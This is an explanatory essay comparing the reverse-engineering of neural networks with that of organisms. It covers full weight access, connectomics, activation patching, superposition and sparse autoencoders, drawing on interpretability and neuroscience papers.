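# Why neural networks may be harder to reverse-engineer than organisms

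## What is being compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program built from simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The trained network often works very well, but the people who trained it mostly cannot explain how.

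Biologists face a similar problem with the products of evolution, and interpretability researchers freely borrow their vocabulary and some of their methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal numbers, as essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists apply to brain scans. Researchers who compare the two jobs usually say the network is easier to reverse-engineer, because they can read and change every number in it. The argument that organisms are easier is less familiar, and it depends on what exactly the job is.

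### Reverse engineering in three steps

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as a cycle of three steps, which are the same for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The researcher splits the thing into simpler parts, proposes what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests the proposal. If the test fails, the researcher revises the proposal or splits the thing differently. By the paper's standard, someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

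Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a good biological example, a mouse experiment published by Li and colleagues in 2016. The mouse has to wait briefly before moving. During the wait, nerve cells in the anterior lateral motor cortex fire in a pattern that predicts which movement is coming. This region exists in both hemispheres, which gave the experimenters two known parts to study. They also had three possible explanations for how the pattern survives the wait: circuits within one hemisphere might sustain it, both hemispheres might hold it as backup copies, or each hemisphere might depend on the other.

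To choose among these, the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere. The pattern was off course during the silencing and recovered quickly afterward. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. The best reading is that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and that an intact one can restore the other.

Tests of this kind are easy to over-interpret, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with birdsong. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain makes the song fall apart at once, but permanently destroying it harms the song only for a while before the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate damage is a poor guide to what the region contributes. Similarly, when a researcher switches off one component of a neural network, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from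 input to input.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they change with every input.

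For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers come one after another, and each reads from that list and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads that work side by side, and each head has its own way of deciding which other tokens to draw on. Multi-layer perceptron layers, or MLP layers, work on one token at a time, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, put their share at about two thirds of all weights. Leaving aside attention and a rescaling step, an MLP layer does this:

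new stream = old stream + W_out · σ(W_in · old stream + b_in) + b_out

The W and b terms are weights. The symbol σ stands for a nonlinearity, a fixed function that acts on each number separately and roughly lets positive values through and flattens negative ones. Each number σ outputs is one neuron. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about five million neurons. These bear little resemblance to nerve cells. As He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out, a nerve cell has a rich chemistry and distinct internal working parts, while an artificial neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a function to it.

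A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or being Python code. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular mixture of many activations and need not correspond to any single neuron. People in the field admit that the definition of a feature is loose, and Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property of the input that most humans would recognise. A circuit is a set of connected neurons, attention heads or features that together carry out an identifiable computation.

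Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the right units for reverse-engineering a neural network. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. Some representations also seem to spread across several layers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. They had to construct the model's parts before they could study them, so they trained a second network to imitate its MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They then gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, Austin. They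 proposed that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin, while a more direct shortcut operates in parallel.

The researchers tested the proposal on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features in their place, the model answered Sacramento.

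As in the mouse experiment, the researchers intervene on a part and check whether the rest of the system changes as their account predicts. The mouse experimenters started with a region in two halves that was already known from anatomy, whereas the Anthropic team had to build its parts. Those parts fit imperfectly, because the imitation does not fully reproduce the original model and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, but note that biologists know what a cell is, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

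All of a neural network's weights are available to read, but even a complete description of the network may not explain its behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out a language model completely as one gigantic mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining why the model did what it did in a given case. An explanation in terms of mechanisms has to name parts, say how they act on one another, and show how their organisation produces the behaviour. He and colleagues similarly note that a full map of the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

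### How researchers have drawn the comparison

Gurnee and colleagues give the most hopeful version of the comparison in a list of questions and answers at the end of their paper. They argue that organisms turned out to be partly legible to humans even though natural selection, like training, did not aim for legibility. Organisms have limited energy and space, and they are built from the same kinds of genetic material and protein, so the same motifs recur. Networks also have limits, including their number of weights and nonlinearities.

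Gurnee and colleagues also concede that most work on mechanisms had dealt with small or toy models, while frontier models, the most capable of their day, grew much faster. Methods that did scale up had often given results that were easy to misread. Their largest model had 6.9 billion weights, which they estimated was more than an order of magnitude smaller than frontier models. But cells, genes and brains must have looked just as hopeless to the first people who studied them, and whole disciplines can now intervene in living systems and engineer them. Gurnee and colleagues believe that networks can be reverse-engineered completely, with effort comparable to what biological systems demand.

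Biologists have been doing this large amount of work for generations, and a fruit fly today is, for most purposes, the same as one from a century ago. If interpretability needs work on the same scale, it matters a great deal whether the networks it studies stay the same for long enough.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of what neuroscience could offer the field, lists reasons why neural networks may be easier to study than brains and reasons why they may be harder. Networks are easier to study in that researchers have full access to them, powerful tools for editing them and no noise to contend with. However, their representations appear to be denser and more tangled than the brain's. Brains also tend to place nerve cells with similar responses near one another, which gives researchers a clue that networks generally lack. In addition, brains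 develop under the guidance of a genome that constrains their architecture, and related species share many of the resulting principles, so a finding in one animal helps researchers understand another. Conventional networks have no true inheritance or developmental constraints, and Mineault and colleagues expect that biologists' methods for comparing species would need substantial reworking before they could be used on networks.

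Researchers estimated in 2024 that the largest transformers had far fewer weights than a human brain has connections, and they did not list size among the network's disadvantages. Any difficulty from size must therefore come from the networks' growth or from the cost of the tools used to study them.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) offers an explanation for why brains would be less tangled than artificial networks. In an idealised network, one can often rotate the pattern of activity, mixing every unit with every other, and compensate elsewhere so that the computation stays the same. There is then no reason to expect any single unit to be meaningful by itself. Nerve cells, however, cannot fire at a negative rate, and they have limited energy and space. Whittington and Dorrell argue that constraints like these break the rotational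 symmetry and leave single cells whose responses a researcher can interpret. Brains and artificial networks differ only in degree in this respect, because the nonlinearity in an MLP layer breaks the symmetry too. This is why Gurnee and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the outputs of that nonlinearity, and not for entries in the residual stream.

He and colleagues suggest that functions may be harder to localize in artificial networks than in brains. If brains learn by more local rules than networks do, brains may end up more modular, which could make it easier to match a step of the algorithm to a piece of tissue. How brains learn is still in dispute, though. The same paper reports evidence from mice that many kinds of information, such as what the animal sees and what state it is in, can appear in activity across the whole brain, so brains may be less modular than this comparison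 assumes.

None of these researchers measured the difference between the two jobs. Gurnee and colleagues make their comparison in an appendix, Mineault and colleagues in a box, and He and colleagues in a few paragraphs of discussion. All of them think interpretability is worth pursuing. Their remarks are informed guesses about what the difficulties are, and each difficulty needs separate evidence to show whether it is real.

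### The argument and its terms

Put together, the case that networks are harder to reverse-engineer than organisms rests on five claims.

1. Networks pack many features into overlapping codes, so their parts are hard to separate.
2. Functions have no fixed place in a network, so there is no anatomy to tell a researcher where to look.
3. Models grow, possibly faster than the tools for studying them.
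4. Developers replace their models within months, so an account of one may be obsolete by the time it is finished.
5. There is no lasting species of network about which knowledge can build up.

Full weight access, the ability to read, run and alter every weight and activation, is one large advantage to set against all five. In 2021 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed what this access offers over neuroscience, and both Gurnee and colleagues and He and colleagues refer to his list. Developers have this access to their own models, but outsiders have it only for open-weight models, whose weights are public.

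All five claims could be true and the conclusion still false, because the advantage of perfect access and unrestricted experiments might outweigh them. That advantage helps with some of the problems more than others. Overlapping codes and a missing anatomy would trouble even a researcher with a single model and unlimited time, and being able to run any experiment helps directly with both. Growth and replacement are problems because researchers have limited time, and perfect access to this year's model does not by itself explain next year's. How much that matters depends on transfer, the reuse on one model of a finding or tool made on another. If most findings transfer, replacement is a minor problem and the lack of a species is mainly an inconvenience. If few do, researchers have to start over with each release.

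"Harder" is also ambiguous. It can mean that reaching a given level of understanding takes more years, that it takes more labour and computation, or that more of the system's behaviour remains unexplained when the work stops. Networks may be harder than organisms in one of these senses but not in another. An experiment on a network may take an afternoon where one on mice takes months, but many such network experiments may still explain a smaller share of what the system does.

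## What full access to the weights gives a researcher

The best-known case that neural networks are easier to reverse-engineer than brains is Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists, and he thinks his field should exploit them as ruthlessly as it can. He still held this view in 2026, when he gave a keynote at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by a neuroscientist in the audience, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so people who cannot figure out the models probably cannot figure out the brain either.

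Many of the examples in the 2021 note come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Some of the six advantages have carried over to language models better than others.

### Recordings and wiring diagrams

Olah can record every neuron in a network while it processes as many inputs as he likes, and millions are not unusual. The recordings have no noise and the neurons don't fatigue. If he forgot to save something, he can run the same input through exactly the same neurons again.

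*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), the largest study to combine recordings of nerve cells in the neocortex with a map of their wiring, used a single mouse. The researchers recorded about 75,900 nerve cells while the mouse watched videos, in 14 sessions over about a week. Each session included about 84 minutes of video. Nerve cells do not respond identically each time, so the researchers used ten of those minutes to repeat the same minute of film and measure how reliable the responses were. They recorded only excitatory cells, which push other cells towards firing, and they measured activity indirectly, using a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell.

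To find the connections between these cells, the team had to remove the tissue and slice it. Staff watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days while it cut roughly a cubic millimetre into almost 28,000 sections. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph them. The resulting map covers more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the contact points between nerve cells, but people have checked only a subset of the cells for errors. The Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) reports that the whole project took seven years and more than 150 people. In 1979 Francis Crick gave a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its nerve cells, as an example of something it was no use asking for. The team came close to getting it, but nobody can go back to that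 mouse and record a cell they missed.

Olah's second advantage is that he can read the weights directly. Biologists work for years to get a connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which, and even then they do not know how strong the connections are. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the cells through a stack of microscope images, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement from the British research funder UKRI, mentions 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories.

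Researchers who simulate the fly's brain from this map have to fill in a lot of missing information. They assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and they infer from the predicted chemical messenger whether the connection excites or inhibits. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so a count of synapses is a rough guide to strength. Their images lack the resolution to show electrical synapses. The software found roughly 130 million chemical synapses, but the team could attach the receiving end of fewer than half to a reconstructed cell.

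The maps are getting bigger. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a connectome of the male fly in September 2026. It covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, has over 166,000 nerve cells and 125 million connections, and took a decade. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, a companion paper to the 2024 fly connectome, calls a whole mouse brain, with around 100 million nerve cells, "currently intractable". The research charity Wellcome recommends aiming to map one within 10 to 15 years. Its report *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading alone would take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a way to automate proofreading and so has an interest in the estimate, puts the cost of that step at between $7 billion and $21 billion.

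Instead of doing all this work, a researcher studying a neural network can copy a file that contains the exact strength and sign of every connection. Researchers have this advantage and the complete recordings with language models, just as they did with InceptionV1.

### From image networks to language models

The third advantage Olah lists is that image networks reuse weights. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same small detectors at every position in the image, so a researcher who understands the edge detector for the top left corner also understands the one for the bottom right. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He compares V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, which has about 150 million nerve cells, with early vision in InceptionV1, which even on a generous definition has about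 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a small team to look at each one.

Transformers gain something similar by sharing weights across tokens. An MLP layer applies the same weights to each token, so GPT-3 has about five million neurons whether the text is ten tokens long or two thousand. Without sharing, a text of two thousand tokens would need ten billion. But layers do not normally share weights with one another, so the five million neurons are distinct. If a researcher spent ten minutes on each neuron, the early vision of InceptionV1 would take about a month of working days and GPT-3 about 400 years. Sharing still saves a lot of work, but at this size it no longer lets people study every neuron by hand, which was what Olah liked about it.

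The fourth advantage, optimized inputs, also suits images better than text. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs' heads. It might be detecting the whole head, an ear, fur, or something in the background that dog photographs tend to share. To find out, the researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the neuron's activation. Everything that appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron more active. If a whole dog's head appears, with the ears in the right places, the neuron is detecting heads. Olah cautions that regularization, the extra constraints researchers impose to keep such images from dissolving into noise, also affects what appears.

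Text can't be adjusted in small steps like this, because a token can't be moved slightly from "cat" toward "dog" the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Researchers can search over combinations of tokens instead, but more often they collect the real passages that activate a feature most strongly. This brings back the problem of coincidental correlations that Olah wanted to avoid.

Neuroscientists now borrow this advantage by training an artificial network to predict how an animal's nerve cells respond, then optimizing images on that network. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes such a stand-in, or digital twin, for the mouse in Bae and colleagues' study. Olah worried in 2021 that an image optimized this way might contain things that excite the artificial network but make no difference to the real cell. *Functional bipartite invariance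 in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a partial check of this kind of twin on three more mice. The researchers fitted one network directly to the animals' recorded responses to still images and another to the twin's simulated responses, and the two networks produced very similar optimized images. This result is reassuring about the twin, but it compares one artificial network with another, so it does not settle Olah's worry by itself.

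### An intervention, step by step

The fifth advantage is the ability to intervene. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics, which makes chosen nerve cells sensitive to light so that an experimenter can silence them or make them fire. Olah can do the same to any neuron in a network and can also edit individual weights. He mentions work by Bau and colleagues, who removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons. Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent blind to one enemy without affecting its other skills.

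Researchers who study language models often use a subtler intervention called activation patching. Take a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", and suppose that each country's name is a single token. The two prompts then differ in one token and line up everywhere else. The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the France prompt and save all the activations.
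2. Run the Italy prompt. For both runs, write down d, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". It is positive for France and negative for Italy.
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but stop at one place, such as the residual stream at the token "Italy" after the tenth layer. Replace the numbers there with the ones saved from "France" at the same place, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
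4. Write down d for this patched run and work out how much of the difference the patch made up:

share recovered = (d_patched − d_Italy) / (d_France − d_Italy)

In a hypothetical example, if d is 4 for France, −4 for Italy and 2 after the patch, the share recovered is 6/8, or 75%. A share of zero means the patch did not change d, and a share of one means the model behaves as though it had been given "France".

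The researcher repeats this for every layer and every token. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the country's name, so a patch there turns the Italy run into the France run exactly. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final token, "is", so a patch there also produces the France run's prediction. The layers in between are more informative. At some depth, patching the country's name stops working and patching "is" starts to work, which means that attention heads have moved the information from the first token to the second. Patching the outputs of individual heads around that depth can identify which ones moved it.

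The choice of prompts limits what the researcher can find. A component with the same activations in both runs will show no effect, even if the model depends on it, because the patch replaces its activations with identical ones. The components that process the word "capital" may therefore go unnoticed, and finding them would take another pair of prompts, perhaps one about France's capital and one about its language. Copying from the France run into the Italy run also tests only whether the copied activations are enough to change the answer. To test whether the model depends on them, the researcher has to copy from Italy into France, and later components may partly compensate for that change.

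Even with these limits, no one can do this to a mouse, because the animal never goes through the same moment twice and an experimenter cannot set many thousands of its nerve cells to the exact values they had at another moment.

Patching is so good at finding which parts of a network affect a behavior that people can mistake finding a part for explaining it. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies identify a neuron or circuit with a causal effect without explaining what it does. In their example, researchers had traced the recall of certain facts to the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues later found that intervening on those layers would not necessarily edit the facts effectively. Neuroscientists similarly knew for a long time which brain circuits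 were involved in processing speech, but they understood much better what each part did once they had worked out what steps the processing should involve.

### The same network for everyone who can get it

The last advantage Olah lists is that researchers can all study the same network. He and his collaborators know that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. When a colleague elsewhere posts an image made with that network, Olah can recognise by eye which neurons went into it. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting nerve cell cannot give it to anyone else to study, and usually loses access to it before long because probes have to come out and animals die.

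However, a biologist who finds a cell in one fly can often tell colleagues where to find its counterpart in theirs. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that researchers regard a fly's nerve cells as identifiable from one individual to the next, and a companion project sorted the cells into more than 8,400 types. Where the new connectome overlapped with an earlier one from a different fly, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. But the main cells of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning smells, varied a good deal. Male and female flies share about 95% of their brain cells, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Olah's network is identical for everyone, which is better still, but it is only one network, and language-model researchers no longer all study the same model.

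Researchers also often cannot get the model they most want to study. InceptionV1 was public, but outside evaluators of a closed frontier model get only the access its developer grants. Someone who can only send the model text and read its replies cannot do the third step of the patching experiment. Open-weight models allow it, but they are generally less capable than the best closed ones, and running a large one takes expensive hardware.

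Connectome researchers have shared their data more freely than the developers of closed frontier models, who don't release their weights. The 2024 fly connectome was open to any fly researcher years before it was finished, and the team credits this openness with speeding up the work. Anyone can now download the fly connectome, and Bae and colleagues have published their mouse data too.

### Why access is not understanding

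In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a computer chip to which they had complete access. They simulated the MOS 6502, which ran early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines, transistor by transistor. They knew every connection, could record everything and could disable any part. The behaviours they studied were three video games the chip ran, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Because engineers had designed the chip, the correct explanation of how it worked already existed, and Jonas and Kording could compare their results with it.

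They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse a brain. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors mattered for only one game. Each belongs to a small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, which that game needed and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the screen, although none had a simple connection to brightness. The analyses picked up real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

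Engineers fully understand the chip, including its intermediate levels, where transistors form logic gates and gates form adders and registers. The study's result therefore shows a weakness in the methods rather than a limit on what can be understood about the chip. This weakness is a bigger problem for people who study neural networks, because nobody designed a network's intermediate levels and nobody has the answer to check against.

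Disabling one transistor at a time is a crude experiment, and something like activation patching might have done better. A researcher could have run the chip on two sums that differ in one digit, swapped the states of a few transistors between the runs, and seen when the answer changed. That could well have led them to the adder. People can test whether a given method works. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscience's standard tools on artificial networks, because there is little evidence that these tools are good at quickly finding what neuroscientists are looking for.

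Efforts to map the human brain disappointed neuroscientists, as the wiring map of *C. elegans* had. Some had expected that a sufficiently detailed map would lead to explanations of what the brain does. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who said these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". They think one reason is that a circuit rarely corresponds neatly to one mental operation. Another is that the brain contains far too much for researchers to study without some idea of what they are looking for.

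Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, worry that a trained network may not have a short explanation. They start from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. People understand that code, but not the millions of weights that training produces.

Lillicrap and Kording think that whether people can understand a trained network depends on how far it can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Go has no known short set of rules for playing well. Any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better, and people who have tried to distil the game into books have mostly failed. Recognising objects seems to be like Go. At the time of their paper, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on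 ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and even the compressed networks made no sense to a human reader.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network is hard to compress because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions a red one. A network that has learned such facts has to store them somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect a system with broad abilities to be even harder to compress than one that only plays Go. They also reject the comparison with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past states soon stop mattering, whereas each nerve cell may be unique and its state may depend on the animal's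 whole life.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to write down everything a language model knows on a few pages, but understanding a mechanism does not usually require that. A biologist can explain how cells make proteins from DNA without reciting the genome, and a researcher might likewise explain how a model looks up a fact without listing all the facts. Researchers have to investigate how much of a model's behaviour comes from such general mechanisms and how much from a vast number of special cases. Lillicrap and Kording do not show that the special cases dominate everywhere.

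They also say it would count against their view if someone wrote a powerful network directly, without training it, as a person with a good intermediate description of how networks work could do. Olah's note gives a small example, in which Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large chunk of a neural network from scratch and spliced it into a model. That is far short of writing a whole image classifier or language model by hand, but it suggests that parts of a network can have a description people can use.

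Lillicrap and Kording mean their argument to apply to brains as much as to networks, so it does not by itself make networks the harder case. They say there can be no doubt that understanding an ImageNet network is far easier than understanding a human brain, because researchers have all the information and can run any experiment. They also allow that brains could turn out to be easier if they are strongly modular, roughly linear or very noisy. That possibility depends on how the system is organised, which access to the weights does not change.

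Some researchers advise studying how a system learns instead of what it has learned. A network's developer is in a much better position to do this than a neuroscientist, because the developer wrote the learning rule and chose the training data. Outsiders with an open-weight model often lack this advantage, since many developers publish the weights but not the data.

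## Overlapping codes: superposition and the dispute about it

The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a network's parts are hard to separate. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, where the number of dimensions is the length of the list of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do this and explained when it is useful. Much of the field came to see superposition as the reason single neurons are so hard to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to propose the idea, published an essay arguing that he and everyone else had misread the evidence.

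### How features can share dimensions

If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the activations in Elhage and colleagues' account are the sum

activations = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

To read feature i, a later layer multiplies the activations by Wᵢ, number by number, and adds the results. If every direction has length one and is at right angles to all the others, the sum is exactly xᵢ. But a space of d dimensions can contain only d directions at right angles to each other. If there are more than d features, some directions overlap, and one active feature makes others look slightly active. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

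Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, for example, and few are part of a description of music. Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, and a nonlinearity can remove small false readings.

The simplest case has two features and one number to store them in. Suppose the network stores h = x₁ − x₂. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When only one feature is present, both readings are correct. When both are present at equal strength, h is zero, so both features are lost.

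If each feature independently occurs in 10% of inputs, both occur together in 1%. Sharing the number therefore causes errors on 1% of inputs, while reserving it for the first feature would mean missing the second on 10%. If both features were always present, sharing would cause an error on every input.

### What the toy experiments found

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by itself. They generated lists of n artificial features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between zero and one. A network had to compress the list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

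h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusted W and b to minimize the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers varied the sparsity S and the importances, and trained a second version without the ReLU for comparison.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in the example above. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by about 0.31, but a negative b can push the resulting false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. The version without a ReLU never used superposition.

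The explanation is a trade-off in which representing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference with the others. Without a ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit of the extra feature. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active, so sparse features can share dimensions with little error. As the researchers varied the importance of an extra feature, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

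Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute the absolute values of features in superposition. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron, but said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One reason for caution is that the artificial features in the basic experiments were independent. No two were more alike than any other two, so the network couldn't save space by merging similar ones.

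### How much room there is

The residual stream of a language model with several billion weights often has 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles. If we take one direction as an axis, the squares of the other direction's d coordinates add up to one and so average 1/d. The coordinate along the axis, which is the overlap, is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 (0.016) for d = 4,096.

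Suppose that 40 features are active, each with strength one, and a later layer reads a feature that is absent. It picks up 40 small overlaps, positive and negative, which partly cancel to leave a typical total of √(40/4096), or about 0.1. A feature that is present reads about one, so with a cutoff of 0.5, an absent feature would appear to be present about once in five million readings. With 400 active features, the typical total rises to 0.31, and about 5% of the absent features would appear to be present. So the number of features active at once matters much more than the number the network can represent.

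The number it can represent is potentially enormous, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than some small amount ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is at most N²·exp(−dε²/2). If this is less than one, at least one set of N directions has no such pair. Solving for N gives room for about

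N = exp(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and a maximum overlap of 0.1, N is about 28,000. Doubling d squares N, to about 780 million. Keeping d at 4,096 but allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises N to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Training may fit in more directions than random choice does, but these figures are not estimates of how many directions a real model uses.

If a model does use many more directions than dimensions, a perfect recording of its activations is not enough to identify its features. There are endless ways to write the same 4,096 numbers as a sum of directions from a much larger set. A researcher can hope to find the right combination only by assuming that few features are active at a time.

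### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that uses this assumption to look for the directions. Researchers build one like this:

1. They run the model on a large body of text and save the activations x at one place, such as the output of one MLP layer, for every token.
2. An encoder turns x into a longer list, f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), with one entry for each candidate feature.
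3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations as x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss below.
5. For each entry, a person or a language model reads passages in which it is active, describes what they have in common, and tests the description on other passages.

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on active entries, weighted by λ. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text on which language models perform differently, uses ReLU so that features are never negative and only add to one another. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions to match.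 A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each token.

The penalty makes the autoencoder understate a feature's strength. If a single feature has strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The difference stays in the remainder, x − x̂. TopK avoids this error but leaves out whatever does not fit in k entries. The remainder may also contain features too rare for the dictionary to have learned. Dean Ball's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

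One entry can also absorb another. Suppose a model represents the token "lion" with two perpendicular directions, "starts with L" and "lion", each at strength one. A dictionary with an entry for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. If its "lion" entry points halfway between the two directions instead, that entry alone can reconstruct the activations at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training favours the solution with the lower penalty. The "starts with L" entry then does not activate on "lion", and a researcher who relies on it will wrongly conclude that the model has not represented the first letter.

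Features also split, so one general entry in a small dictionary may become several specific entries in a larger one. Researchers have broken entries down further by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. The number of features they find therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they choose, and they have to train a new dictionary to see the next level of detail.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionaries are reproducible. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the entries one to one, as closely as they could. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

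Two dictionaries of about 32,800 entries each for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words.

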